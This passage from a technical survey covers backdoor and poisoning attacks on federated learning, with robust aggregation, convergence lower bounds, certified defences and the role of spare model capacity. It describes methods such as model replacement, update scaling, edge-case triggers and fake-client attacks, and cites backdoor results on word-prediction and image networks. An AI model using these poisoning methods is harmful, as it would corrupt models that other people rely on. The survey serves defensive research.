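| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The first three robust rules did worse than plain averaging, even under attack, and grouping recovered much of the loss. Centred clipping, from *Learning from History*, did well without grouping. It limits how far each update can be from a starting guess, usually the previous round's result. It provably meets the standard with up to 10% hostile clients, but the proof gives c = 4,000. At that value, the permitted squared error exceeds h² once more than one client in 4,000 is hostile. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the smallest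 constant, so the evidence that the rule works well in practice is mainly experimental.

### From one round to a whole training run

A rule that limits the damage in each round can still fail over many rounds, because a hostile client can add a small bias in the same direction each time and hide it in the random variation between honest updates. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds can have an error that further training does not remove.

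They solved this with momentum, where each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging partly cancels an honest client's random errors but not a repeated bias, which becomes easier to detect. The proof assumes that the same clients are hostile throughout, and the method requires every client to take part in every round. Full participation is realistic for a group of hospitals, but not for millions of phones that each join only occasionally.

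With momentum and a robust aggregator, the paper on bucketing proves a convergence theorem for clients with different data. Let f be the average loss on honest clients' data, σ the size of the random errors in each client's gradient, and ζ a measure of heterogeneity, the typical distance between one honest client's true gradient and the average. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient of f is at most of the order of

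cδζ² + σ√((cδ + 1/n)/T) + 1/T

leaving out factors that depend on the loss function and the starting point. The last two terms shrink towards zero as training continues. The first does not, so training may stop short of the optimum when there are hostile clients and the honest ones have different data.

#### Why no server can do much better

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can remove this remaining error in general, because a server cannot tell an unusual honest client from a hostile one. Their proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same information. Suppose ten clients train a single parameter x. Nine have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and the tenth reports the loss x²/2 − 10x, which is lowest at x = 10.

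If the tenth client is honest, the average loss is x²/2 − x and the right answer is 1. If it is hostile, only the other nine count and the right answer is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. That answer will be at least 0.5 away from the right one in at least one case. More rounds of training do not help, because they do not reveal whether the tenth client is honest.

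Limiting attackers to data poisoning does not help much either. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound of the same order, δζ², for attackers who can corrupt only their own data. They also showed that the trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of this order even when hostile clients can send any update. Both results cover loss functions that satisfy a condition somewhat weaker than strong convexity. For these functions, the worst-case error of a defence against model poisoning is little higher than that of one designed only for bad data. The results are relevant to systems like Google's newer one, which limits hostile phones to data poisoning.

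### How overparameterisation helps training converge

The lower bound depends on honest clients continuing to send different gradients. If one model can fit all their data, these differences eventually disappear, and Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can then reach the optimum despite hostile clients.

Suppose one honest client holds the point x = 1, y = 2 and another holds x = 3, y = 4. A model that predicts the same number everywhere cannot fit both points. Its best prediction is 3, where one client's update would lower the prediction and the other's would raise it, so a hostile client's update would not look unusual. The line y = x + 1 fits both points. Once training reaches it, both honest clients send updates of zero, and a hostile update stands out. If honest clients are the majority, a robust aggregator must then return zero.

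The theorem replaces the fixed limit on heterogeneity with a limit that shrinks during training:

average of ‖∇fⱼ − ∇f‖² ≤ B²‖∇f‖²

Here fⱼ is the loss of honest client j, and B is a constant. At the optimum, ∇f is zero, so every honest client's gradient must be zero too. If B² is below 1/(60cδ), the term cδζ² disappears from the convergence bound and ∇f approaches zero.

This condition is strict. With the proved constant for centred clipping and 1% hostile clients, honest gradients could typically differ from their average by only about 2% of the average's length. Karimireddy and colleagues note that adding back a fixed amount of heterogeneity always allows a smaller B², but also brings back the remaining error. In their experiments on digits, B² fell as they widened the network, which supports the idea that larger models bring honest clients closer to agreement.

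#### Why this does not rule out backdoors

Spare capacity therefore seems to help the defender here, while Wang and colleagues argued that it helps the attacker. Both claims can be true because the convergence theorem is about the average loss on honest clients' data, and models that fit those data equally well can still behave differently on inputs that trigger a backdoor.

These differences remain even when honest clients agree. In the last example, adding k(x − 1)(x − 3) to the line y = x + 1 gives a curve that fits both clients' points for every k, but k = −1 changes the prediction at x = 5 from 6 to −2. Convergence of the honest loss does not determine which curve training reaches.

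An attacker still has to influence that choice, and agreement among honest clients makes this harder. The permitted error in a round is proportional to the honest spread, so it shrinks to zero as the clients come to agree. But errors can accumulate before then, and their total depends on how fast the spread shrinks. Suppose cδ is 0.01, so the typical error in a round can be a tenth of the honest spread, and the spread starts at 1. If the spread halves every round, the errors add up to at most 0.2. If it shrinks by only 1% per round, they can add up to 10. Honest clients would not correct drift in a direction that leaves their own loss unchanged.

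To rule out a backdoor this way, a defender would have to show that the total drift is too small to reach any backdoored model. The convergence theorem does not require such a proof. Karimireddy and colleagues call defence against backdoors a "challenging and open problem" and say that their work concerns overall accuracy.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

In all these bounds, fewer hostile clients mean less damage. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers had assumed far too many. Published attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients. In a system the size of Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones.

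Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, proposed assuming that attackers control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. They estimated that buying a phone for such an attack costs about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with access to that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords. An insider who could tamper with the app could probably also control the server, which robust aggregation assumes is honest.

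Random sampling also helps, because if 0.01% of clients are hostile and the server samples 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile client. In experiments on CIFAR-10, attacks within the proposed limits reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 86.6% to 85.1% with data poisoning and 82.9% with model poisoning. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on all three datasets tested. Clipping also needed much less computation than Multi-Krum, whose computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round.

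However, these attacks targeted overall accuracy, so the conclusion does not carry over directly to backdoors. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model poisoning reached 50% backdoor accuracy under plain averaging with a hostile share of exactly 0.01%. Data poisoning needed 0.5%, which is above the proposed limit. A small hostile share may therefore protect well enough against backdoors from data poisoning, but against model poisoning the server also needs clipping or a similar defence.

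The argument is also weaker for small groups. In a network of 20 hospitals, one hostile hospital is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered model poisoning unlikely in such networks because the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. This gives a reason to trust the members, but it doesn't show that the aggregation rule would withstand a hostile one.

Later work questioned the estimate for large systems. *MPAF* (2022) accepts that compromising many real phones is expensive but proposes that an attacker register fake clients instead. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a hybrid attack that compromises a few real clients and trains an image generator on their data to supply many fake clients with realistic examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues had anticipated fake accounts and argued that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity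 checks before using federated learning. The deployment argument therefore depends on those checks, since a provider can reasonably assume a very small hostile share if it verifies devices well, but not if it lets anyone register.

### Recent defences

Newer methods try to cover the cases that clipping or a median misses. Fenaux and colleagues observe that robust aggregation works best against updates far from the honest average, so an attacker can get past it by staying close to that average. They add a second step after each round, in which the server briefly trains the combined model on a small clean dataset. This should erase a weakly planted backdoor. A strongly planted one would survive, but planting it takes a large deviation, which robust aggregation should catch.

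The combination stops every backdoor if the second step removes all those small enough to pass the first. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences achieves this but do not prove it. But a backdoor built as in Theorem 1 leaves every output on clean data unchanged, so training on clean data may do little to remove it, however small it is. Fenaux and colleagues begin the clean training with a high learning rate, which may disturb such a backdoor anyway, but this needs testing.

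The server also needs clean data, which federated learning is meant to avoid collecting. In the main set-up, the server has 2,000 images, which is 4% of the training set and fewer than the average client has. A trusted client, volunteers or a public dataset could supply them. But a dataset that small will probably contain few of the rare inputs that edge-case backdoors use.

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needs no clean data and instead adjusts the defence to how much clients differ in each round. When updates are similar, the server exaggerates their largest entries relative to the smaller ones to expose a hidden backdoor. When updates are spread out, it does this less, to avoid rejecting honest clients with unusual data. It then treats the group of clients whose updates are most alike as honest and compares the others with that group. This is risky if attackers coordinate. FoolsGold,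 an earlier defence that *MARS* describes, makes the opposite assumption and gives less weight to updates that closely resemble one another. When honest clients differ widely, the lower bound still applies, because the updates alone may not contain the information the server needs.

A defence can address this by examining what a model does as well as how far its parameters moved. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, ARGUS, for networks that train without a server. Each participant tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives. An honest model trained mostly on one class can cause a false alarm because it leans towards that class, so participants compare the patterns they found. They should recover similar patterns from a model that contains a real trigger, whereas the patterns behind false alarms depend on each participant's own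 data and tend to look random. This gives honest participants a way to distinguish unusual data from an attack without relying on distances between updates. However, the method is designed mainly for small patches in images, and an edge-case backdoor has no trigger to reconstruct.

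## The case that a limited attacker can be certified against

Theorems about robust aggregation bound how far hostile clients can move the model or raise its average loss, but even a small move may change a particular prediction. A certificate is a proof that the prediction will not change as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit. The main methods for obtaining certificates are adding noise to the model, voting among separately trained models, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one client can affect training.

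### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate compares a training run in which all the clients are honest with one in which some are hostile, within the stated limit. It proves that the two resulting models give an input the same label, whether or not that label is correct. If honest training alone produces a model that labels a Southwest Airlines plane as a truck, the certificate guarantees only that the attacked model will also label it as a truck.

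Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certificates cover at least m hostile clients. Accuracy on the test set cannot fall below this figure, whatever m clients do. Calculating it requires the true labels, which a server has for a test set but not for the inputs that users send.

The comparison between clean and attacked runs works in both directions. If corrupting m clients cannot change a label, replacing m hostile clients with honest ones cannot change it either. A server that does not know whether it has been attacked can therefore calculate a certificate from its current model and prove that a clean run would have given the same label. The proof holds only if at most m clients are hostile. If there are more, they may have produced both the wrong label and the certificate that supports it.

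### Clipping the model and adding noise

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, proposed one of the first certificates for federated learning, aimed specifically at backdoors. Their method changes what the server does in each round:

1. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model, as usual.
2. If the model's parameter vector is longer than a bound ρ, the server shrinks it to that length. Ordinary norm clipping shrinks each client's update instead.
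3. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients.
4. After the last round, the server clips the model again and makes many noisy copies of it, 1,000 in the experiments. The copies vote on the label of each input.

#### Why the vote stays the same

The proof covers hostile clients that all attack in the same round, using model replacement, and then behave honestly. They train on a mixture of clean examples and examples altered by a trigger of limited length. Xie and colleagues assume that a small change to an example causes a proportionally small change to the gradient, and that the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley. Convexity stops the difference between the clean and attacked models from being amplified at each training step. Under these assumptions, the attack can move the averaged model only a limited distance,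 d.

The noise then hides much of this difference. The noisy models from a clean run are distributed around one point, and those from an attacked run around a point d away. If d is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that most noisy models are about equally likely in either run. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, which is d²/(2σ²). Later rounds apply the same honest training to both, which cannot increase the divergence.

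The last step concerns the vote. Let a be the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning label and b the share that vote for the runner-up. The winner stays the same if the divergence is at most

D = −log(1 − (√a − √b)²)

For a vote of 70% to 10%, D is about 0.32, so the label is safe if the attack has moved the final model by no more than 0.8σ. For a vote of 90% to 5%, the limit rises to 1.2σ. The server has to estimate the shares from a finite number of copies, so Xie and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error.

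#### What the radius depends on

The certified radius in CRFL is the length of the longest trigger that the proof covers. For R identical hostile clients, it is

σ√(D/2P) / (R p γ τ η q L)

where p is each hostile client's weight in the average, γ is the factor by which it scales its update, τ is its number of local training steps, η is its learning rate, and q is the poisoned share of its data. L measures how strongly the gradient responds to changes in the data, and P reflects the honest rounds after the attack.

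In the main MNIST experiment, one of 20 clients was hostile, scaled its update by 10, and poisoned 5% of its data. With the paper's other settings and a vote of 70% to 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3, well above the trigger's length of 0.1. Two hostile clients would halve the radius to 0.64. If there were only one hostile client but it poisoned all of its data, the radius would fall to 0.06, too small to cover the trigger.

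In theory, the radius grows without limit as more honest rounds follow the attack, because each round multiplies P by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, which is below 1. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. The radius did not grow in the experiments, which Xie and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. But they set ρ to at least 200 times σ, which makes the factor so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds would matter. Lowering the factor to 0.95 would require ρ to be only about twice σ. The noise in each parameter would then typically be half as large as the length of the whole parameter vector, and would overwhelm what the model had learned.

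#### Which models it covers

Xie and colleagues tested single-layer logistic regression models, which were neither deep nor overparameterised, on MNIST, on EMNIST with letters as well as digits, and on 1.8 million loan records divided among clients by US state. More training noise extended the certificates to longer triggers but lowered accuracy. The certified radii were much larger when the server used the geometric median rule RFA, because it gave the hostile clients very little weight. If RFA failed to detect an attack, the hostile clients would keep more weight and the radius would be smaller.

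The proof does not extend to deep networks, because their loss is not convex. Xie and colleagues also note that nobody knows how to calculate L efficiently for general neural networks. Larger models pose a further difficulty, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 0.9 in the MNIST model, which has 7,840 weights, but about 32 in a model with 10 million. CRFL is therefore not a counterexample to the claim by Wang and colleagues about high-capacity models.

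#### Attacks outside its limits

A server cannot check how much of a client's data is poisoned or how far the client has scaled its update. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that a hostile client can change its data as much as it likes, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against even one hostile client. CRFL's theorem still holds because it never covered such a client, but the objection shows how much the theorem assumes about the attacker.

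CRFL can also certify very little under stronger attacks. Under the attack in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), it could not certify any test input against a trigger longer than 0.0035. The certified radius shrank with more training rounds because the attack lasted longer. CRFL's original theory assumes that the attack happens in one round and that honest clients weaken it during the rest of training.

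*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) derives a similar radius for another aggregation rule. This radius also shrinks with more attackers, more scaling and more poisoned data. The paper uses the largest radius of any test input to represent the whole model, which makes the model look safer than it is on most inputs.

### Voting among separately trained models

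*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduces a method that needs no assumptions about what hostile clients send. The server forms many groups of clients, trains a separate model with each group, and labels an input by a vote among the models. A hostile client may completely control the model of any group it belongs to, but it cannot affect the other groups' models.

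Suppose a server divides 1,000 clients into 50 non-overlapping groups of 20, and each group trains one model. For some input, 35 of the models vote "plane", 12 vote "truck" and 3 vote for other labels. The worst a hostile client can do is change its group's vote from "plane" to "truck", which reduces the lead by two. If 11 hostile clients in 11 different groups do this, "plane" still wins by 24 votes to 23. With a twelfth, "truck" would win by 24 votes to 23. The prediction is therefore certified against any 11 hostile clients.

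In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of hostile clients that the prediction can withstand is

⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The server has to fix all the random choices in training, so that a group with no hostile clients produces exactly the same model in both runs.

This proof does not depend on how many parameters the models have, whether the loss is convex or what the hostile clients send. It allows for a perfect backdoor in the model from every group with a hostile client, and relies on the other groups' models to outvote the backdoored ones. Voting can work with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of each group's updates.

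#### Results with random and disjoint groups

In the original version, the server draws each group at random, so a client can belong to several. Cao, Jia and Gong trained 500 models on MNIST, each with 10 of 1,000 clients. If 20 clients are hostile, about 18% of all possible groups contain at least one of them. That share of the votes could move from the winning label to the runner-up, so the label is safe if it leads by more than about 37 percentage points. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 hostile clients and fell to zero with 61.

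The server can't train a model for every possible group of 10 clients, because there are far too many, so it estimates the full vote from 500 models and allows for sampling error. Even if all 500 agree, the lead that remains after this allowance is large enough to withstand only 60 hostile clients. Training more models would raise that number very little, because with 67 hostile clients, more than half of all possible groups of 10 contain at least one.

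FLCert adds a version with disjoint groups, like those in the example. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups of about two, certified accuracy on MNIST with 100 hostile clients was 81% when the images were spread evenly across clients and 74% when clients' data differed more. Cao and colleagues also applied the method to deeper networks, including the convolutional network ResNet20, on CIFAR-10.

Certified accuracy on inputs with triggers was similar to that on ordinary inputs, because a model trained by honest clients mostly ignores a small trigger. The certificate then guarantees that the vote ignores it too. Rare natural inputs are harder to certify because the honest models may disagree about them.

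#### What voting costs

Splitting the clients into groups reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. With no hostile clients, a single model trained by all the clients was more accurate than the vote among the groups' models. With more groups, the vote can withstand more hostile clients, but accuracy falls further.

The server also has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction. The clients need not do extra work if the groups are disjoint, because each client then helps train only one model. In one MNIST test, Cao and colleagues kept the clients' workload the same as in ordinary federated learning and still certified 73% of inputs against 100 hostile clients, compared with 74% after longer training.

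Very small groups are bad for privacy. In a group of two, a client that knows the old model, the new model and its own update can work out the other client's update by subtraction. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the client needs only the sum of the updates. A hostile client could therefore learn about its partner's data even if the vote removed its backdoor.

The proof behind the certificate also assumes that any group with a hostile client fails, even if the group uses robust aggregation. In practice, a group of 20 that uses a median might withstand one hostile client. Cao, Jia and Gong proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the groups train. A robust rule within each group may still help in practice, but in the FLCert experiments the median and trimmed mean gave about the same certified accuracy as plain averaging, and Krum gave less.

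*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) identifies a major limitation of provable defences, which is that they can withstand only a small number of hostile clients. When clients are split into disjoint groups, the guarantee allows at most half as many hostile clients as there are groups, even if the honest vote is unanimous. Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed 0.01% as the limit on the share of hostile clients in model poisoning. In a system of a billion phones, that would be 100,000 hostile phones, and guaranteeing that they could be outvoted would take about 200,000 groups, each with its own model.

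Voting is more practical for small networks, where it is hardest to argue that hostile clients are rare. Twenty hospitals could form five groups of four, each training its own model, and a unanimous vote would withstand any two hostile hospitals. However, each model would have to be accurate with only four hospitals' data.

### Voting when clients hold different data

Random groups can work badly when clients hold different kinds of data. Suppose each of 100 clients has images of only two digits, and 20 clients share each pair of digits. A random group of five clients then has about a 32% chance of containing no images of a given digit. If there are 20 groups, about six will train their models without any 7s, for example, and these models will usually vote for another digit when given a 7.

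*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this set-up and proposed a way to give each group a mix of data. Each client first trains briefly on its own data and sends the server an update. The server clusters similar updates to infer which clients hold the same kind of data, then builds each group by taking one client from each cluster. In the MNIST experiments, this gave 20 groups that each covered all ten digits.

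With 50 training images per client and no attack, certified accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 89.7% for random groups. The table shows a much greater benefit with hostile clients.

| Certified accuracy stays above | Hostile clients, mixed groups | Hostile clients, random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |

Nine is close to the maximum for 20 groups. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, mixed groups withstood up to about twice as many hostile clients as random groups. The results varied more there because the clustering sometimes failed to separate the clients correctly.

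Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile client could alter its first update to influence which cluster it joins. This may be more serious than they suggest, because the vote count assumes that a hostile client affects only one group. A false update that changes the clusters could also change how the server groups the honest clients, and several models would then differ from those of an unattacked run. The certified figures are valid if the attack begins after the server has formed the groups, but the proof does not cover an attack on the grouping itself. Clustering also requires the server to see each client's first update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

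### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop anyone from telling from a result whether a particular person's data was used. It does this by limiting how much any one person's data can change the result, which is also what a defender against hostile clients wants.

Training is differentially private at the level of the client if, for any two sets of clients that differ by one client and any set E of possible models,

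P(model in E with the first set) ≤ e^ε × P(model in E with the second set) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. The server achieves this by clipping updates and adding noise, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, but with enough noise for a formal guarantee. Unlike CRFL, this method limits each client's influence in every round, whatever the client sends.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this limit into a certificate. Because training is random, they predict the label with the highest average confidence across many training runs. Let A be that average for the top label and B the average for the runner-up. If δ is zero, one hostile client can divide A by at most e^ε and multiply B by at most e^ε. With k hostile clients, each factor becomes at most e^(kε), so the top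 label stays ahead if

k < log(A/B) / (2ε)

For example, if A is 0.9, B is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so the prediction is certified against two hostile clients. The full theorem includes δ, which lowers the limit.

#### How many clients it can certify against

Adding noise lowers ε, which raises the limit, but it also makes the model less confident, which brings A and B closer together and lowers the limit. The best amount of noise therefore depends on the task. In a test with 200 clients and only two MNIST digits, 0 and 1, Xie and colleagues obtained the largest certificates at an ε of about 0.63. These covered about four hostile clients, or 2% of the total, and the model's accuracy without an attack was 97%.

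Better models would not have raised this number much. With the experiment's values of ε and δ, the formula gives a limit of about 4.5 even when the model is completely confident in the right digit. Stronger certificates would need a smaller ε or δ without making the model much less confident. Distinguishing planes from birds in CIFAR-10 required more noise, with an ε of about 0.15, and a network pretrained without privacy on a related set of images. The certificates also covered fewer hostile clients as the honest clients' data differed more from one another.

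These experiments used small convolutional networks, which CRFL's proof does not cover. The differential privacy proof applies to networks of any size, because it depends only on the limit on each client's influence. Larger models may still be harder to certify if the noise makes them less accurate or less confident.

#### A limit on the attacker's overall success

The same method can limit an attack's success across many inputs. Let J be a cleanly trained model's average loss on backdoor inputs with the attacker's labels. A low loss means the backdoor works well. Xie and colleagues proved that k hostile clients cannot reduce the expected loss below roughly e^(−kε)J, minus a small amount that depends on δ.

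At an ε of 0.63, two hostile clients could therefore not reduce the loss below about 28% of its clean value. This limit comes closer to a guarantee against a backdoor than a certificate for one prediction does, but it applies only to a chosen set of backdoor inputs. It also limits the loss rather than backdoor accuracy, so a model could give the attacker's label on many inputs before its loss reached the limit. In experiments, the limit was close to what real attacks achieved with few hostile clients, but much less close with many.

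#### What the certificate costs

The server cannot calculate the average confidence exactly, so it has to estimate this average by repeating the whole training process. Xie and colleagues used 1,000 runs to estimate certified accuracy. When they allowed for sampling error at 99% confidence, the certificates generally covered fewer hostile clients. The server must also be trustworthy, because in their design it sees each client's update before clipping it and adding noise.

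Repeated training also weakens privacy, because every run reuses the clients' data. The paper adds up ε across runs, so 1,000 runs at an ε of 0.63 give a total of 630, which is no meaningful protection. Using fewer runs preserves more privacy but makes the certificate less reliable. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues certified predictions against up to four hostile clients with a total ε of 10.15, but with only 80% confidence. Even at that total, the formal guarantee allows one client's participation to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 25,000.

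More precise accounting might reduce the noise or the number of runs needed. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter certificates by using every (ε, δ) pair that a training method satisfies, instead of just one. These certificates are for centralised training and also cover limited changes to the test input.

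## Does spare capacity cause the vulnerability?

Wang and colleagues expected larger models to be easier to backdoor because they have more spare capacity. If spare capacity is the cause, a smaller or more tightly constrained model should be safer. But the vulnerability could also arise because attackers target rare inputs, because honest clients differ from one another, or because regularisation (any penalty or limit that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its data) is weak.

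### Memorisation capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) precisely defines spare capacity for centralised training with two classes. The attacker picks a trigger that does not change an input's true class, adds it to examples of one class, and puts them in the training set with the other class's label. The learner then picks any classifier that makes the fewest training errors.

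In a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, let h* be the member that labels everything correctly. The family's memorisation capacity is the largest number k for which some k separate regions of input space can be labelled in all 2ᵏ ways by classifiers in the family that still agree with h* on real data with probability 1.

For example, suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes once, at 0.5. If the family allows up to five label changes, a classifier can use two extra changes to mislabel the single point 0.2 and two more to mislabel 0.8. Both points have zero probability of occurring, so accuracy on real data stays perfect. The memorisation capacity is therefore at least 2.

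Manoj and Blum proved that an attack is possible if the family can memorise at least one region made up of triggered inputs, and impossible if it can memorise none. A capacity of k allows k backdoors with different triggers at once. To make the attack succeed on all but a share ε of triggered inputs, with probability 1 − δ, the attacker needs at most on the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

poisoned examples. Here V is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear, so a defender cannot dilute the poison by collecting more clean data.

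The formula gives no reason to think that a larger family needs less poison, because V grows with the size of the family. Any capacity above zero is enough for one backdoor, and additional capacity allows more.

### The linear case

Linear classifiers have spare capacity when the data do not span the input space. If the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s.

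Suppose a spam filter has three features, the third of which counts a character that ordinary emails never contain. The correct score is the first feature minus the second, which always lies between −2 and 2, and negative scores mean spam. An attacker adds the character once to some spam emails and labels them legitimate. The learner can fit both the ordinary and the altered emails by giving the third feature a weight of 4. Ordinary emails keep their scores because their third feature is zero, but any spam email with the character scores at least 2 and gets through.

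Theorem 1 shows only that a backdoored model exists. Here, an ordinary learner trained on the poisoned data produces one, and the backdoor also works on most triggered emails outside the training set.

The attacker does not even need to know which directions are free. Suppose the data occupy 20 dimensions out of 2,000, and the trigger is a random direction of length 1. The part of it inside the data's subspace has a typical length of √(20/2,000), or 0.1, and the part outside has a length of about 0.995. If clean inputs are comfortably more than 0.1 from the decision boundary, adding the trigger leaves their true class unchanged, and the part outside gives the learner something to associate with the wrong label. With only 21 dimensions, about 0.98 of the trigger's length would typically fall inside the subspace, where it could change the true class. In general, Manoj and Blum's proof requires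 d to be at least on the order of

s log(s/δ) / γ²

where γ is the smallest distance from a clean input to the boundary. Halving this distance quadruples the number of dimensions required.

If the data instead fill a solid region of the whole space, leaving out points exactly on the boundary, linear classifiers through the origin have zero memorisation capacity. Two such classifiers that agree on almost all of the region must agree on all of it, so the attacker has no points to relabel.

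### A learner that exposes the poison

Unused dimensions do not help the attacker if the learner limits the length of its weight vector. Suppose every clean input is at least γ = 0.5 from the best boundary, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner requires scores of at least 1 for legitimate emails and at most −1 for spam, and limits the weight vector's length to 1/γ = 2, which is just long enough to fit the clean data.

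To fit both a spam email and its triggered copy, the classifier would have to raise the score from −1 to 1, but a trigger of length 0.5 can raise it by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit them all, and the learner can tell from the remaining training error that something is wrong. This holds even if the space has thousands of unused dimensions, so the number of parameters is a misleading measure of this learner's vulnerability.

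The warning is reliable only if the learner knows γ and the clean data fit perfectly. A few accidental labelling mistakes could cause the same error. Manoj and Blum proved a similar result for other classifiers when the learner knows the set of possible triggers and trains its model to give the right label whichever trigger is applied. In their MNIST experiment, this method's training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

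Neither method transfers easily to federated learning. Both require the learner to measure its loss on the poisoned data. The server has no access to training examples, and a hostile client can ignore limits on local training. An edge-case backdoor also has no trigger that the learner could include in its set.

### Rare inputs and inputs that never occur

Memorisation capacity counts only regions that real data never reach, whereas edge-case backdoors use real inputs that occur rarely. The impossibility result is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Its proof relies on the fact that a classifier that mislabels nearly all target inputs, which have total probability μ, must have an error of nearly μ on real data. The attack then fails Manoj and Blum's definition of success, which requires this error to be arbitrarily small.

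If μ is 0.001, however, the backdoor lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which few defenders would notice. Even with a linear classifier that has zero memorisation capacity, an attacker can tilt the decision boundary slightly so that a small fraction of inputs is mislabelled. The attacker has little choice over which inputs these are, but would have much more with a more flexible model. Spare capacity may therefore matter in practice mainly because it lets an attacker choose which inputs are mislabelled.

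The theorems also provide little information about exact numbers for deep networks. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that arguments based on VC dimension do not explain how well neural networks perform on new data.

### Experiments on model size

Wang and colleagues varied the size of two networks in simulated federated training. In VGG-9, the convolutional network they used for CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor was easier to plant when they widened the layers and harder when they halved the width. The other network was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. It classified tweets as positive or negative, and they set the length of its word vectors and the size of its internal state to 25, 50, 100 or 200. The backdoor was easy to plant at 100 and 200 but harder at 25 and 50.

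The smaller models were also less accurate on the main task, so these tests do not isolate the effect of spare capacity. A small LSTM may fail to learn a backdoor for the same reason that it performs poorly on ordinary tweets. The image test compared only overparameterised networks, since even at half width VGG-9 has far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has training images.

Wang and colleagues divided the images in the first test unevenly among clients. They spread the tweets in the second test uniformly at random, so its honest clients differed only by chance. Model size mattered in both tests, which suggests that its effect does not depend on honest clients holding very different data.

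#### Regularisation and larger image networks

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily different models learn a trigger in centralised training. They minimised

clean loss + β × poisoned loss + λ × penalty on large weights

and raised β gradually from 0 to 1. If the loss on triggered test images falls steeply as β rises, the model learns the backdoor easily. They tried this with simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, on pairs of image classes.

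Stronger regularisation (a higher λ) generally slowed the learning of the backdoor. Some settings gave high main-task accuracy and low backdoor accuracy. In linear classifiers, the weights grew longer as the model learned the backdoor, which fits Manoj and Blum's argument about limiting the length of the weights. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings, so the right amount of regularisation depends on an attack that the defender has not seen.

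Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on a ten-class dataset. The table shows the percentage backdoor accuracy, with main-task accuracy in brackets.

| Poisoned share | Passes through the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6 (95.9) | 72.0 (97.8) |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6 (97.4) | 80.7 (98.8) |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0 (95.7) | 94.4 (98.3) |
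| 15% | 50 | 88.9 (97.2) | 95.1 (98.9) |

With 5% poisoned data, the larger network's backdoor accuracy was about 30 points higher, but its main-task accuracy was only one or two points higher. This is better evidence than the LSTM test that size has an effect, because both networks learned the main task well. But the networks also differ in depth and in the features they learned during pretraining. The amount of poison mattered more than size. Tripling it more than doubled ResNet-18's backdoor accuracy after 10 passes and left only a small gap between the networks.

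### Evidence from language models

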